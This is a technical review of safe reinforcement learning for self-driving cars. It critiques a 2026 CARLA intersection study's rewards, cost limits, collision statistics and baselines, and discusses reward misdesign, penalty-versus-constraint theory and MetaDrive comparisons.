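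The benchmark's three seeds per environment now look like too few for a single task. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster suite that runs on graphics processors, and trained PPO and seven safe methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 90 per cent of the average score with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and further seeds reduced it much less. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20, because the first runs happened to agree. Ray and colleagues' averages over 18 environments are more reliable than these single-task figures suggest, but a driving study with a single intersection cannot average over environments in this way.

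The baseline and the constrained method also need the same code and equal tuning. OmniSafe compared its own TRPO with those of two other libraries on a running-robot task, and the average returns were 3,313, 4,256 and 7,185. Tomilin and colleagues found that narrowing the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on a box-pushing task from 25 to 81 while keeping the cost within the limit. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 64.5 at 0.3. Their main comparison was fair because it used 0.3 for every method that clips, but a researcher who tuned only the constrained method could have concluded that the cost limit improved performance.

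Safety Gym's protocol leaves open whether a baseline's reward should include a safety penalty. Ray and colleagues kept all information about cost out of the reward. They object that a penalty's size is hard to choose and that even a well-chosen penalty does not keep the robot safe throughout training.

Tomilin and colleagues tested both kinds of baseline, ordinary PPO and PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward. The table shows their results for the Point robot on a goal task with a cost limit of 25.

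| Difficulty | PPO: return / cost | PPO with penalty: return / cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 27.1 / 10.2 | 34.3 / 24.9 |
| Level 2 | 30.0 / 97.3 | 23.5 / 50.2 | 16.7 / 7.3 |
| Level 3 | 25.7 / 192.7 | 14.8 / 87.5 | 7.0 / 18.8 |

At level 1, whether PPO-Lagrangian raises or lowers the cost depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary PPO, it reduces the cost by three-quarters and slightly lowers the return. Compared with PPO with a penalty, it more than doubles the cost and raises the return, because the penalty had made the robot more cautious than the limit required. At level 3, the same penalty leaves the cost at 3.5 times the limit. Across all eight tasks, PPO with a penalty stayed within the limit on seven at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3, while PPO-Lagrangian did so on seven, eight and eight.

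The baselines in the intersection study lose 100 points for a collision, so they resemble PPO with a penalty more than Safety Gym's PPO. The gap between these baselines and the constrained methods therefore depends partly on whether 100 points was a large or small penalty for that intersection.

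## The 2026 CARLA intersection study

Lian and colleagues deliberately made their intersection hazardous by including the cyclist, the tailgating car and the car alongside in every episode. The collision rates are therefore useful for comparing the algorithms in a difficult situation, but not for estimating how often cars driven by them would crash in ordinary traffic, where a crossing rarely involves all three hazards at once.

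### The crossing

The setting is a four-way junction with traffic lights in Town 03, one of CARLA's maps. The ego vehicle gets a random destination in each episode and has to go straight on, turn left or turn right. The cyclist waits until the ego vehicle is within 25 metres and then adopts one of three modes at random:

- **Rush** (probability 0.4): the cyclist crosses at a speed between 5 and 7 metres per second, or 18 to 25 km/h.
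- **Yield** (0.3): the cyclist gives way.
- **Hesitate** (0.3): the cyclist slows down as if to give way, pauses for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, and then accelerates to rushing speed.

The cyclist crosses in about 70 per cent of episodes, usually moving faster than the ego vehicle, which averaged only 11 to 14 km/h after training. At 14 km/h, a car that brakes moderately hard (5 metres per second squared) stops in about 1.5 metres, but braking is risky because the car behind keeps a gap of just one metre. Swerving is also risky because the car alongside can change lanes freely.

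### Reward and costs

With the published weights, the reward at each step is

$$R = 3\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{|v-v^*|}{v^*}\right) - 0.5\,\mathbb{I}(v<v_{\text{idle}}) - 0.1\,y^2 + 100\,\mathbb{I}(\text{goal}) - 100\,\mathbb{I}(\text{collision}) - 5\sum_i P_iH_i$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v^*$ the target speed, $v_{\text{idle}}$ the speed below which the car counts as idling, and $y$ its sideways distance from the planned path. The car earns up to 3 points per step for driving at the target speed and loses half a point for idling. Lian and colleagues do not give the target speed, the idling threshold or the discount factor.

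The last term penalises risk before any collision happens. $P_i$ stands for the probability of hitting road user $i$. It is zero when the time to collision is above 1.5 seconds and rises to 1 as that time approaches zero:

$$P_i = \left(1-\frac{\text{TTC}_i}{1.5}\right)^2$$

$H_i$ stands for harm, which Lian and colleagues define as the change in the ego vehicle's own velocity in a crash:

$$H_i = \frac{m_i}{m_{\text{ego}}+m_i}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

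where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed of the two road users. This definition gives little weight to cyclists, because hitting a light object barely slows a car. Suppose that a 1,500 kg car travels at 4 metres per second and a cyclist, weighing 90 kg with the bicycle, approaches from the side at 6. With 0.75 seconds to a collision, the risk penalty is about 0.5 points per step. For another 1,500 kg car at the same speed and angle, it would be 4.5 points. The penalty reflects the danger to the ego vehicle's occupants much better than the danger to the cyclist.

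The constrained methods also use the same events as costs, with two costs for each of the three hazards. Lian and colleagues give the limits as a plain list of six numbers, and the table is based on the assumption that these follow the order in which they list the hazards elsewhere.

| Cost | Amount | Limit for cyclist | Limit for side vehicle | Limit for rear vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 50 on impact | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
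| Risk | $5P_iH_i$ per step | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The collision limits are very strict. If a collision has a cost of 50 and the average cost per episode may not exceed 0.1, the car can hit the cyclist in at most one episode in 500. Discounting would relax this, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the probability of a collision ten seconds into the episode would still have to stay below about 1.5 per cent. The risk limit for the cyclist may have no effect. With the masses and speeds above, a car that drives straight into the cyclist accumulates a risk cost of only about 20, and the limit is 100.

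No constrained method with published figures for each hazard met all three collision limits in the evaluation. BAP-SRL, the safest, hit the cyclist in 2 per cent of episodes, the rear vehicle in 3 per cent and the side vehicle in 4 per cent. Without discounting, those rates are 10 to 20 times the limits. In this study, "constrained" therefore describes how a policy was trained, not whether it kept within its limits.

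### The proposed method

BAP-SRL stands for Bayesian adaptive priority safe reinforcement learning. It extends PPO-Lagrangian to deal with constraints that conflict, as when braking for the cyclist invites a rear-end collision. Lian and colleagues found that the gradients of some pairs of constraints often pointed in opposing directions while PPO-Lagrangian trained, so that they partly cancelled out. Their method multiplies each cost advantage not only by its Lagrange multiplier $\nu_k$ but also by a weight between 0 and 1:

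$$w_k = \sigma\big(\ln \nu_k + \rho_k + 3\Delta_k\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The multiplier reflects how hard the constraint has been to satisfy so far, and $\Delta_k$ is mainly the cost advantage of the action just taken. The fixed priority $\rho_k$ is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the side vehicle and −2 for the rear vehicle. With a multiplier of 1 and an action of average risk, the weights are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.12. If the action's cost advantage is 1, they rise to 0.95, 0.82 and 0.73. The weights are used only during training.

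### Results

Lian and colleagues compared nine methods. Four are versions of PPO-Lagrangian that combine the constraints differently: the standard version, Min-Max, one based on CRPO, and GradS, which drops redundant gradients and picks at random among directions that do not conflict.

| Method | Collision rate | Average speed (km/h) | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 30.50% | 14.11 | 14.84 |
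| PPO | 44.00% | 14.22 | 14.68 |
| CPO | 34.29% | 10.95 | 17.59 |
| CUP | 34.34% | 13.39 | 15.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.00% | 11.16 | 17.85 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Min-Max | 26.26% | 11.10 | 17.36 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, CRPO | 16.50% | 12.82 | 16.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, GradS | 46.00% | 12.75 | 15.03 |
| BAP-SRL | 9.00% | 13.27 | 16.88 |

The 2026 CARLA intersection study concludes that the unconstrained methods are efficient but have "unacceptable safety violations", with collision rates above 30 per cent. The figures support this description of TRPO and PPO, but the constrained methods CPO, CUP and GradS also exceeded 30 per cent. All three collided more often than TRPO, and GradS had a slightly higher rate than PPO.

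The baselines were only 0.7 to 3.3 km/h faster than the constrained methods. PPO was about 1 km/h faster than BAP-SRL and saved 2.2 seconds on each successful crossing. Over 100 attempts, PPO completed 56 crossings, saving about two minutes in total, but it had 35 more collisions than BAP-SRL.

Average speed probably understates the baselines' lead, because it includes episodes that a crash cut short. Multiplying average speed by time to goal gives a rough route length of 62 metres for BAP-SRL, 58 for PPO and 53 for GradS. All the methods drove the same three kinds of route, so the lower figures suggest that episodes ending in a crash were slower on average than completed ones. This could happen if the car starts slowly and crashes before it can speed up on the way out. If the true length is about 62 metres, PPO averaged roughly 15 km/h on its successful crossings, nearly 2 km/h more than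 BAP-SRL. The estimate is rough because the mix of turns also differed between methods.

Lian and colleagues report that BAP-SRL improved average speed by 19.55 per cent and time to goal by 2.76 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they are relative to Min-Max, one of the slowest methods. Compared with PPO, BAP-SRL was 7 per cent slower and took 15 per cent longer to reach the goal. It also gave the roughest ride, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 4.66 metres per second cubed, compared with 4.00 for PPO and 2.55 for CPO. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the braking that conflicts require, although they claim "smoother conflict resolution" in their abstract.

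### Where the collisions happened

The breakdown by hazard and manoeuvre covers every method except CUP.

| Method | Hit cyclist | Hit rear vehicle | Hit side vehicle | Success, left turn | Success, right turn | Success, straight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 22.5% | 0% | 8.0% | 72.1% | 71.0% | 66.2% |
| PPO | 36.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 48.7% | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| CPO | 21.4% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 31.3% | 63.6% | 84.4% |
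| PPO-Lagrangian | 16.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 92.3% | 65.8% | 77.8% |
| Min-Max | 11.1% | 2.0% | 13.1% | 86.5% | 55.9% | 78.6% |
| CRPO | 9.0% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| GradS | 30.0% | 0% | 16.0% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 64.5% |
| BAP-SRL | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 90.0% |

The three hazards account for every collision. Every episode ended in either a collision or an arrival, so no car avoided a collision by not crossing.

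Collisions with the cyclist made up 82 per cent of PPO's collisions and 74 per cent of TRPO's. Assuming no collision involved a yielding cyclist, PPO hit about half of the cyclists who crossed, TRPO about a third and BAP-SRL about 3 per cent.

Neither baseline had any rear-end collisions, whereas PPO-Lagrangian had six in 100 episodes. Braking for the cyclist exposes the car to the vehicle one metre behind, so some of the constrained methods probably exchanged one kind of collision for another. Per 100 episodes, PPO-Lagrangian had 20 fewer collisions with the cyclist than PPO and seven fewer with the side vehicle. The overall collision rate counts all collisions equally, but a cyclist is much more easily hurt than someone in a car, so the improvement in safety may be larger than the rate suggests.

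PPO collided more often than TRPO because it did worse on turns, succeeding in about 47 per cent of them compared with TRPO's 72 per cent. PPO succeeded more often than TRPO when going straight on, but in too few episodes for the difference to mean much. CPO's overall collision rate depends heavily on which manoeuvres it happened to get. It failed in more than two-thirds of its left turns, but they made up less than a quarter of its episodes. If each manoeuvre counted equally, its collision rate would be about 40 per cent instead of 34.

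### How certain the differences are

Lian and colleagues give PPO's collision rate as 44.00 ± 49.64. The second number is the standard deviation of single episodes, not a margin of error. Each episode counts as 0 or 100, so the standard deviation follows from the rate ($\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.56} \approx 0.4964$) and adds no information. The uncertainty of the rate is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes. For 100 episodes, this is about 5 percentage points.

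The stated number of evaluation episodes is 100, but several results do not fit it. TRPO's collision rate of 30.50 per cent, for example, would require 30.5 collisions. The likely totals can be worked out from the success rates for each manoeuvre. TRPO's rates match 44 successes in 61 left turns, 44 in 62 right turns and 51 in 77 straight crossings, which makes 139 successes and 61 collisions in 200 episodes. The same method gives 200 episodes for the CRPO version, 99 for Min-Max and 70 for CPO. CUP's collision rate fits 34 collisions in 99 episodes. Lian and colleagues do not explain the differences. They could be harmless, for instance if some simulations failed and others ran twice, but they could bias the rates if the missing episodes were not random.

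The table lists the main differences, calculated from these totals, with their standard errors. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Change of method | Change in collision rate (points) | Standard error (points) | Change in speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to PPO-Lagrangian | −21.0 | 6.5 | −3.1 |
| TRPO to CPO | +3.8 | 6.5 | −3.2 |
| PPO to TRPO | −13.5 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
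| TRPO to PPO-Lagrangian | −7.5 | 5.3 | −3.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian to BAP-SRL | −14.0 | 5.1 | +2.1 |
| CRPO version to BAP-SRL | −7.5 | 3.9 | +0.5 |

Comparing algorithms that share an update rule gives the best evidence about the effect of constraints. Adding a Lagrangian constraint to PPO roughly halved its collision rate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Adding a constraint to TRPO, which gives CPO, slowed the car as much as constraining PPO did but did not measurably improve safety. The other comparisons are less clear. TRPO collided less often than PPO although neither has a cost limit, and the evidence that PPO-Lagrangian is safer than TRPO is weak. The benefit of constraints would have looked much smaller if TRPO, rather than PPO, had been the only baseline.

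Average risk among the constrained methods, based on the risk costs over all time steps, ranges from 0.48 for BAP-SRL to 0.63 for CUP and GradS. The methods fall in the same order by average risk as by collision rate, apart from ties, which suggests that their ranking is not just noise. However, the two measures are not independent, because they come from the same episodes.

### What the ablations add

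BAP-SRL's lead over the other constrained methods depends partly on priorities that Lian and colleagues set by hand. When they set all three priorities to −2, the collision rate rose from 9 to 18 per cent and the rate of hitting the cyclist from 2 to 9 per cent. The 18 per cent rate is slightly above that of the CRPO version and statistically indistinguishable from that of PPO-Lagrangian. The test is not entirely fair to BAP-SRL, because it lowers the cyclist's priority instead of raising the other two, which weakens the constraints overall. Still, the baselines had no equivalent setting. A larger penalty for hitting the cyclist than for other collisions would have been a simple way to give PPO the same preference, but Lian and colleagues do not report testing this.

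They also removed each half of the weighting formula in turn. Without the multiplier and priority terms, the collision rate was 23 per cent. Without the term for the current action, the collision rate was 18 per cent and the average reward fell from 68.32 to 20.18.

The full method's average reward is hard to reconcile with the published weights. With 91 arrivals and 9 collisions per 100 episodes, the 100-point arrival reward and 100-point collision penalty alone would average 82 points. The remaining terms would have to add up to about −14, even though the car could earn speed reward at each of roughly 340 steps. Discounting could explain this by shrinking the late reward for arriving, as could an unreported rescaling of the reward.

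### Seeds and the number of updates

All these standard errors measure how much the result would vary if the same trained policy drove again. They leave out the variation from retraining the policy with a different random seed, which can matter more. Lian and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used, or whether the shaded standard deviation band on their learning curves covers several training runs or the episodes of a single run. OmniSafe's benchmark uses five seeds per task. If the intersection study used only one, the 13.5-point gap between PPO and TRPO might not appear in a second training run.

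A method's final collision rate may also depend partly on when training stopped, especially for the constrained methods. OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports large swings in constraint violations while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian train, with the largest for PPO-Lagrangian, so training could happen to end when violations were low or high.

The listed batch size gives only 20 batches of training data. The TRPO code from OmniSafe (2023) makes at most one policy update from each batch, and none if the line search finds no acceptable step.

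Twenty updates seem very few for a network that starts with random parameters and has to learn to steer, cross the intersection and react to a cyclist. Yet TRPO reached its destination in 69.5 per cent of episodes, almost as fast as PPO. Following the planned path may require little learning. TRPO may also have used smaller batches, since the table of settings is for BAP-SRL. Or the batch size in the table may have an extra zero, as OmniSafe's benchmark uses batches of 20,000 steps, which would give 200 updates over the same amount of driving.

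If TRPO made only 20 updates, its collision rate is that of a policy early in training, and more training could have raised or lowered it. CPO would also have made only 20 updates, and some of them may have served only to reduce cost. That could explain its poor results even if the constraint itself was not at fault. It is also unclear how CPO handled six costs, because OmniSafe's standard policy update takes a single cost advantage, and Lian and colleagues do not describe how they combined the six.

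The Lagrangian methods would have adjusted their multipliers only 20 times, but that could have been enough to matter. Under the published update rule, with a learning rate of 0.035, a steady 20 per cent rate of hitting the cyclist would raise the multiplier by about 0.35 per update, to roughly 7 by the end. Each collision with the cyclist would then count for about 350 points in the training objective, in addition to the 100 points already in the reward. Under PPO, only the 100 points and the risk penalty discouraged hitting the cyclist.

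## Why reward maximisation can accept frequent collisions

The reward in the intersection study subtracts 100 points for a collision, but PPO's car still collided in 44 per cent of episodes. Any finite penalty makes some crash risk worth taking if the alternative is a long enough wait. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how much risk published driving rewards make worthwhile. They reviewed 19 papers and analysed ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the returns of three outcomes: the car stays parked, it reaches its destination, or it drives well until it crashes halfway.

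Under seven of the nine rewards, crashing halfway had a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA. It pays one point per metre of progress but subtracts only 0.00002 points for a collision that causes maximum damage. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes scores about 501 points, and a parked car scores 0. (Another of the seven comes from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

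### The indifference point

The other two rewards rank the trips sensibly, with the crash worst and the arrival best. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If $q$ is the probability that a trip ends in a crash, the indifference point is the $q$ that solves

$$G_{\text{parked}} = (1-q)\,G_{\text{arrival}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

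One of the two rewards is for crossing an intersection in steps of 0.2 seconds. It subtracts 0.01 points per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for arriving. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car runs out of time after 20. The returns are then:

- **Arrival:** 20 steps lose 0.2 points and arriving earns 1, which makes 0.8.
- **Crash halfway:** 10 steps lose 0.1 points and the collision loses 10, which makes −10.1.
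- **Parked:** 100 steps lose 1 point, which makes −1.

The indifference point is $q = (0.8+1)/(0.8+10.1) = 0.165$, so driving has the higher expected return if fewer than 16.5 per cent of trips end in a crash. At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 crossings per crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is 5.56 × 0.02, or 0.11 km per collision.

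With a longer time limit, the same reward can favour crossing at a higher collision risk. The original study also used this reward for intersections with a blocked view, where the limit was 60 seconds. A parked car then loses 3 points, and if the crossing still takes four seconds, the indifference point rises to 35 per cent.

Knox and colleagues compared these results with estimates for American drivers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest, from a system called LeTS-Drive that steers through crowds, breaks even at 1.02 km per collision, which is still about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. This ratio implies roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a typical driver of the same age, since Knox and colleagues assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. (Their printed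 crash return for LeTS-Drive, −515.71, leaves out the speed at impact, but the 1.02 km follows from the correct value of about −2,342.)

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The human figures include only police-reported collisions and cover all kinds of road, whereas the rewards come mostly from short, difficult tasks in simulators, which usually count any contact. These differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

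An indifference point measures how much collision risk is acceptable under a reward, but it does not predict how a trained car will drive. Under all nine rewards, arriving earns more than crashing, so a car that can avoid a collision without losing time earns more by avoiding it. Taking a risk can increase the car's reward only when the safer option is slower.

### Break-even risk at the CARLA intersection

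The same calculation works for the intersection study. Suppose that the ego vehicle can either go before the cyclist or wait two seconds. Waiting takes 40 steps and loses 0.5 points at each, or 20 points in all. The car then earns 100 for arriving, which leaves 80. Going first earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if the car hits the cyclist. With a collision probability of $q$, going first has the higher expected return if

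$$100(1-q) - 100q > 80, \qquad \text{that is, if } q < 0.10$$

A car that maximises this reward will therefore accept up to a one-in-ten chance of hitting the cyclist to save two seconds.

The 10 per cent figure is calculated assuming no discounting, an idle penalty at every step, and no loss of speed reward from crashing. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions for a crossing that takes five seconds, with any collision happening one second after the car sets off.

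| Assumptions | Break-even collision risk |
|---|---|
| As in the calculation above | 10% |
| Idle penalty once a second instead of at every step | 0.5% |
| Speed reward of 2 points per step | 5.6% |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 24% |
| Discount factor of 0.99 and speed reward of 2 points per step | 34% |

Without discounting, the speed reward makes the car more careful, because a crash forfeits that reward for the rest of the crossing. Discounting makes the car less careful. It raises the loss from waiting from 20 points to about 29, because arriving later is worth less, and reduces the difference between arriving and crashing from 200 points to 118. When the speed reward and discounting are combined, waiting also delays all the speed reward, which makes going first even more attractive. The penalty for risky situations has little effect. It adds about 20 points to the loss from driving straight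 into the cyclist, which lowers the break-even crash probability without discounting from 10 to 9 per cent.

These figures are uncertain because Lian and colleagues do not report the discount factor or the target speed. The low average reward suggests that the idle penalty may have applied less often than the published formula implies. If so, the break-even risk could be far below 10 per cent.

With the published weights, their reward would also fail the test that seven of the nine rewards failed. A parked car loses 100 points in ten seconds, the same as the penalty for a collision, but a car that crashes halfway through has earned some speed reward first. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying parked indefinitely loses 50 points, while crashing after seven and a half seconds loses only about 22.

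### Did PPO maximise its reward?

PPO's car hit the cyclist in 36 per cent of all episodes, counting those in which the cyclist gave way. A car that followed the 10 per cent threshold would have waited much more often. Even the highest figure in the table is slightly too low to explain PPO's rate, although a wait longer than two seconds would raise that figure. TRPO's rate of 22.5 per cent would fit a discount factor of 0.99.

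PPO may therefore have failed to find the best policy for its own reward. BAP-SRL's results show that a better one probably existed. Its car averaged 82 points per episode from arrivals and collisions alone, compared with 12 for PPO's. Without discounting, PPO's higher speed would not have made up the difference. Below the target speed, the speed reward at each step is proportional to speed, so a slow car and a fast car earn the same total over the same route. BAP-SRL's car would have had to idle for seven seconds longer per episode to lose its 70-point lead, but its successful crossings took only 2.2 seconds longer than PPO's.

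The comparison is less clear with strong discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for arriving after 17 seconds is worth only about 3 points at the start of the episode, so early speed matters more. Lian and colleagues report that PPO and BAP-SRL earned comparable rewards during training. If taking risks had benefited PPO, its reward should have been clearly higher. The most likely explanation is that the reward penalised collisions only lightly and PPO also collided more often than was optimal under that reward, but the study did not test this.

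### Other likely causes

Lian and colleagues did not test the following causes either, so how much each contributed to the collision rates is a matter of inference.

The harm formula uses only the ego vehicle's own change in velocity, so a collision with a 90 kg cyclist counts for about a ninth as much as one with another 1,500 kg car at the same closing speed. Using the cyclist's velocity change instead would multiply the penalty by 17, and driving straight into the cyclist would lose about 340 points before the impact instead of 20. The formula may have made PPO less careful around cyclists, but the constrained methods trained with it too, so it can't by itself explain why PPO did worse than some of them.

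Collisions also give the algorithm late and infrequent information. Knox and colleagues note that much of a drive's quality becomes clear only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which earlier actions were responsible. Lian and colleagues added costs for risky situations to provide a signal before a crash. PPO's reward contains a similar term, but that term is weak for cyclists.

Rarity is a less convincing explanation for a collision rate as high as 44 per cent. If an episode lasts about 300 steps, a batch of 200,000 steps contains roughly 670 episodes. Almost 300 of them would end in a collision at PPO's final rate, compared with about seven at a rate of 1 per cent. Rarity would therefore make it hard to reduce a collision rate that is already low, but PPO's final rate was still high.

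The objective itself is another cause, because expected return is an average and gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes. A car that always scores 60 points has the same expected return as one that scores 100 in four-fifths of episodes and −100 in the rest.

Ordinary cost limits share this weakness because they apply to expected costs. Some methods therefore add a running total of costs to the state, so that the policy can react to how much of its limit it has used. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a version by Sootla and colleagues that makes the penalty infinite once an episode exceeds the limit, to keep practically every episode within the limit instead of only the average. Such methods can make a car too cautious. In a highway test in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*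 (2023), a policy with a running total was safe but stayed further below its cost limit than necessary. Adding a reward penalty that adjusted to the situation corrected this.

Finally, waiting was unsafe at this intersection because a car followed one metre behind. If waiting leads to a rear-end collision with probability $r$, the break-even risk of going first rises from 10 per cent to 10 per cent plus $r$. The risk penalty also discourages braking. If the ego vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the driver behind does not react for 0.4 seconds, the gap shrinks to 0.6 metres and the closing speed reaches 2 metres per second, giving a time to collision of 0.3 seconds. For two cars of equal mass, the penalty is then 3.2 points per step, compared with 1.3 for a cyclist at the same time to collision but a closing speed of 7.2 metres per second. Until the moment of impact, the ego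 vehicle therefore loses more points for a gentle bump from behind than for a serious crash with the cyclist.

This would explain why TRPO and PPO had no rear-end collisions, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had some. If PPO and PPO-Lagrangian had been equally prone to them, the chance that all six in their combined 200 episodes would involve PPO-Lagrangian is only about 1.4 per cent. But GradS, another constrained method, had none either, and it hit the cyclist in 30 per cent of episodes. Rear-end collisions may therefore depend on whether the car braked for the cyclist rather than on whether the method was constrained. Lian and colleagues show no braking data for TRPO or PPO that could confirm this.

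### Would a larger penalty be enough?

If 100 points is too small a penalty, the designer could raise it. In the two-second example, a collision penalty of $K$ points gives a break-even risk of $20/(100+K)$. A penalty of 1,900 points would lower the break-even risk to 1 per cent, and a penalty of 19,900 points would lower it to 0.1 per cent.

Theory largely supports this objection. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that

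$$\max_{\pi:\; J_C(\pi)\le d} J(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\nu\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\,\Big[J(\pi) - \nu\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the best return a policy can achieve within the cost limit $d$. The right side is the best return with a penalty of $\nu$ per unit of cost, for the most favourable choice of $\nu$. The difference between the two sides, called the duality gap, is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit.

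The proof describes each policy by how often it leads to each state-action pair, with later occurrences discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, so its return and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. As a result, the best achievable return, plotted against the cost limit, is a curve that never bends upwards. A straight line can touch such a curve from above at any point, and the line's slope is the penalty for that cost limit. Restricting the policy to a neural network adds only a small gap if the network can closely approximate any policy.

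Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalties and limits describe the same set of trade-offs. If so, PPO with the right collision penalty could match any constrained method's return at the same expected cost. But they add that finding the right penalty can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because the penalty has no simple relation to the resulting cost. For example, in the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, the same penalty made PPO more cautious than necessary on an easy task and left it well over the limit on a harder one.

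The theorem also applies only when the traffic follows one fixed set of probabilities. A constraint may have to hold for a range of possible traffic behaviour, for example because the simulator is not fully realistic. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of such a problem where the gap is above zero but disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

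### When no fixed penalty gives the right policy

Even when the duality gap is zero, the right penalty may not lead to the right policy. In the go-or-wait example with a 5 per cent collision limit, the best policy goes half the time. The gap is zero at an extra penalty of 200 points per collision, but going and waiting then score equally, so a policy that always goes scores as well as one that goes half the time. At 199 points the car always goes and collides in 10 per cent of episodes, while at 201 it never goes. No fixed penalty singles out the policy that goes half the time.

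*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a robot that has to monitor two areas. From a central state the robot must enter one of the areas, and from an area it can either stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each area and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, which divides the time equally between the three states.

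Suppose that a designer replaces the two requirements with fixed rewards, paying 1 point per step in the centre and $w$ points per step in either area:

- If $w$ is below 1, the robot returns to the centre after every visit. It spends half its time there, which leaves at most a quarter for each area if it divides its visits equally.
- If $w$ is above 1, it enters one area and stays there.
- If $w$ is exactly 1, every policy earns the same, including those that break the requirements.

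Paying more for one area than the other does not help, because the robot then has no reason to visit the less valuable one.

Lagrangian methods have the same difficulty, since each policy update uses a weighted reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that these methods need not converge to the best policy, even though the duality gap is zero. However, if the multiplier keeps changing while the robot operates, the sequence of policies can meet the requirements over time. They therefore make the multiplier part of the state. The policy learns to act for every value of the multiplier, which keeps changing with the robot's record after training. Under their assumptions, the robot then almost certainly meets its requirements in the long run, and its average reward is within a small amount of the best possible, proportional to the multiplier's step size.

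In the go-or-wait example, such a car would go at some junctions and wait at others, depending on its recent record. The long-run collision rate would be right, but the car would start taking risks again after a run of safe crossings, which would be hard to defend on a public road. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, the multipliers changed only during training and the evaluation used a fixed policy, so the guarantee does not cover their constrained methods.

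The counterexamples show that a fixed penalty can fail, but they don't show that it usually will. In the go-or-wait example, return rises linearly with collision risk, so at one penalty value all the policies are equally good. If each further reduction in risk lowers return by more than the last, each penalty has its own best policy. A car that can slow down by different amounts may often be closer to this case.

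### The car that will not move

A large penalty can also stop a car from learning to drive. Suppose that, early in training, the car crashes in half of its attempts to cross. With a 100-point penalty, an attempt has an expected return of 0 points from arrivals and collisions, which is better than waiting. With a 1,900-point penalty, the expected return is −900, whereas waiting for a minute loses only 600 points. Waiting then has the higher expected return, so the algorithm trains the car to stay where it is, and the car gets no driving experience from which to improve.

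Knox and colleagues discuss this as an objection to requiring that rewards enforce human-level safety. They reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or that the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the car improves. A Lagrange multiplier can also raise the penalty during training. In the intersection study it started at 0.001, so the car could gain experience before collisions carried a large penalty. Knox and colleagues suspect that many researchers adjust the reward by hand instead. All eight research groups that described their reward design said they had used trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

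A cost limit does not rule out the problem. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that as the limit approaches zero, Lagrangian methods often either exceed it or stay within it but fail to complete the task. The paper attributes this to inaccurate estimates of future cost. None of the trained cars in the intersection study had this problem.

### MetaDrive: a penalty against a limit

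Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches directly in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates new road maps automatically. For the safety test, they scattered traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on the road. A collision did not end the episode, but each step of contact had a cost of 1. The traffic included no pedestrians or cyclists.

They trained two versions of PPO. One subtracted the cost from the reward, and the other, PPO-Lagrangian, had a cost limit of 1 per episode. They did the same with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old driving data and so needs less new experience than PPO. They trained each method for 500,000 steps with five random seeds and then tested it on unfamiliar maps.

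| Method | Reward | Cost per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalty | 197.3 | 3.33 | 20.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 269.5 | 1.82 | 47.7% |
| SAC with penalty | 327.1 | 3.38 | 80.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 324.2 | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| CPO | 194.1 | 1.71 | 21.0% |

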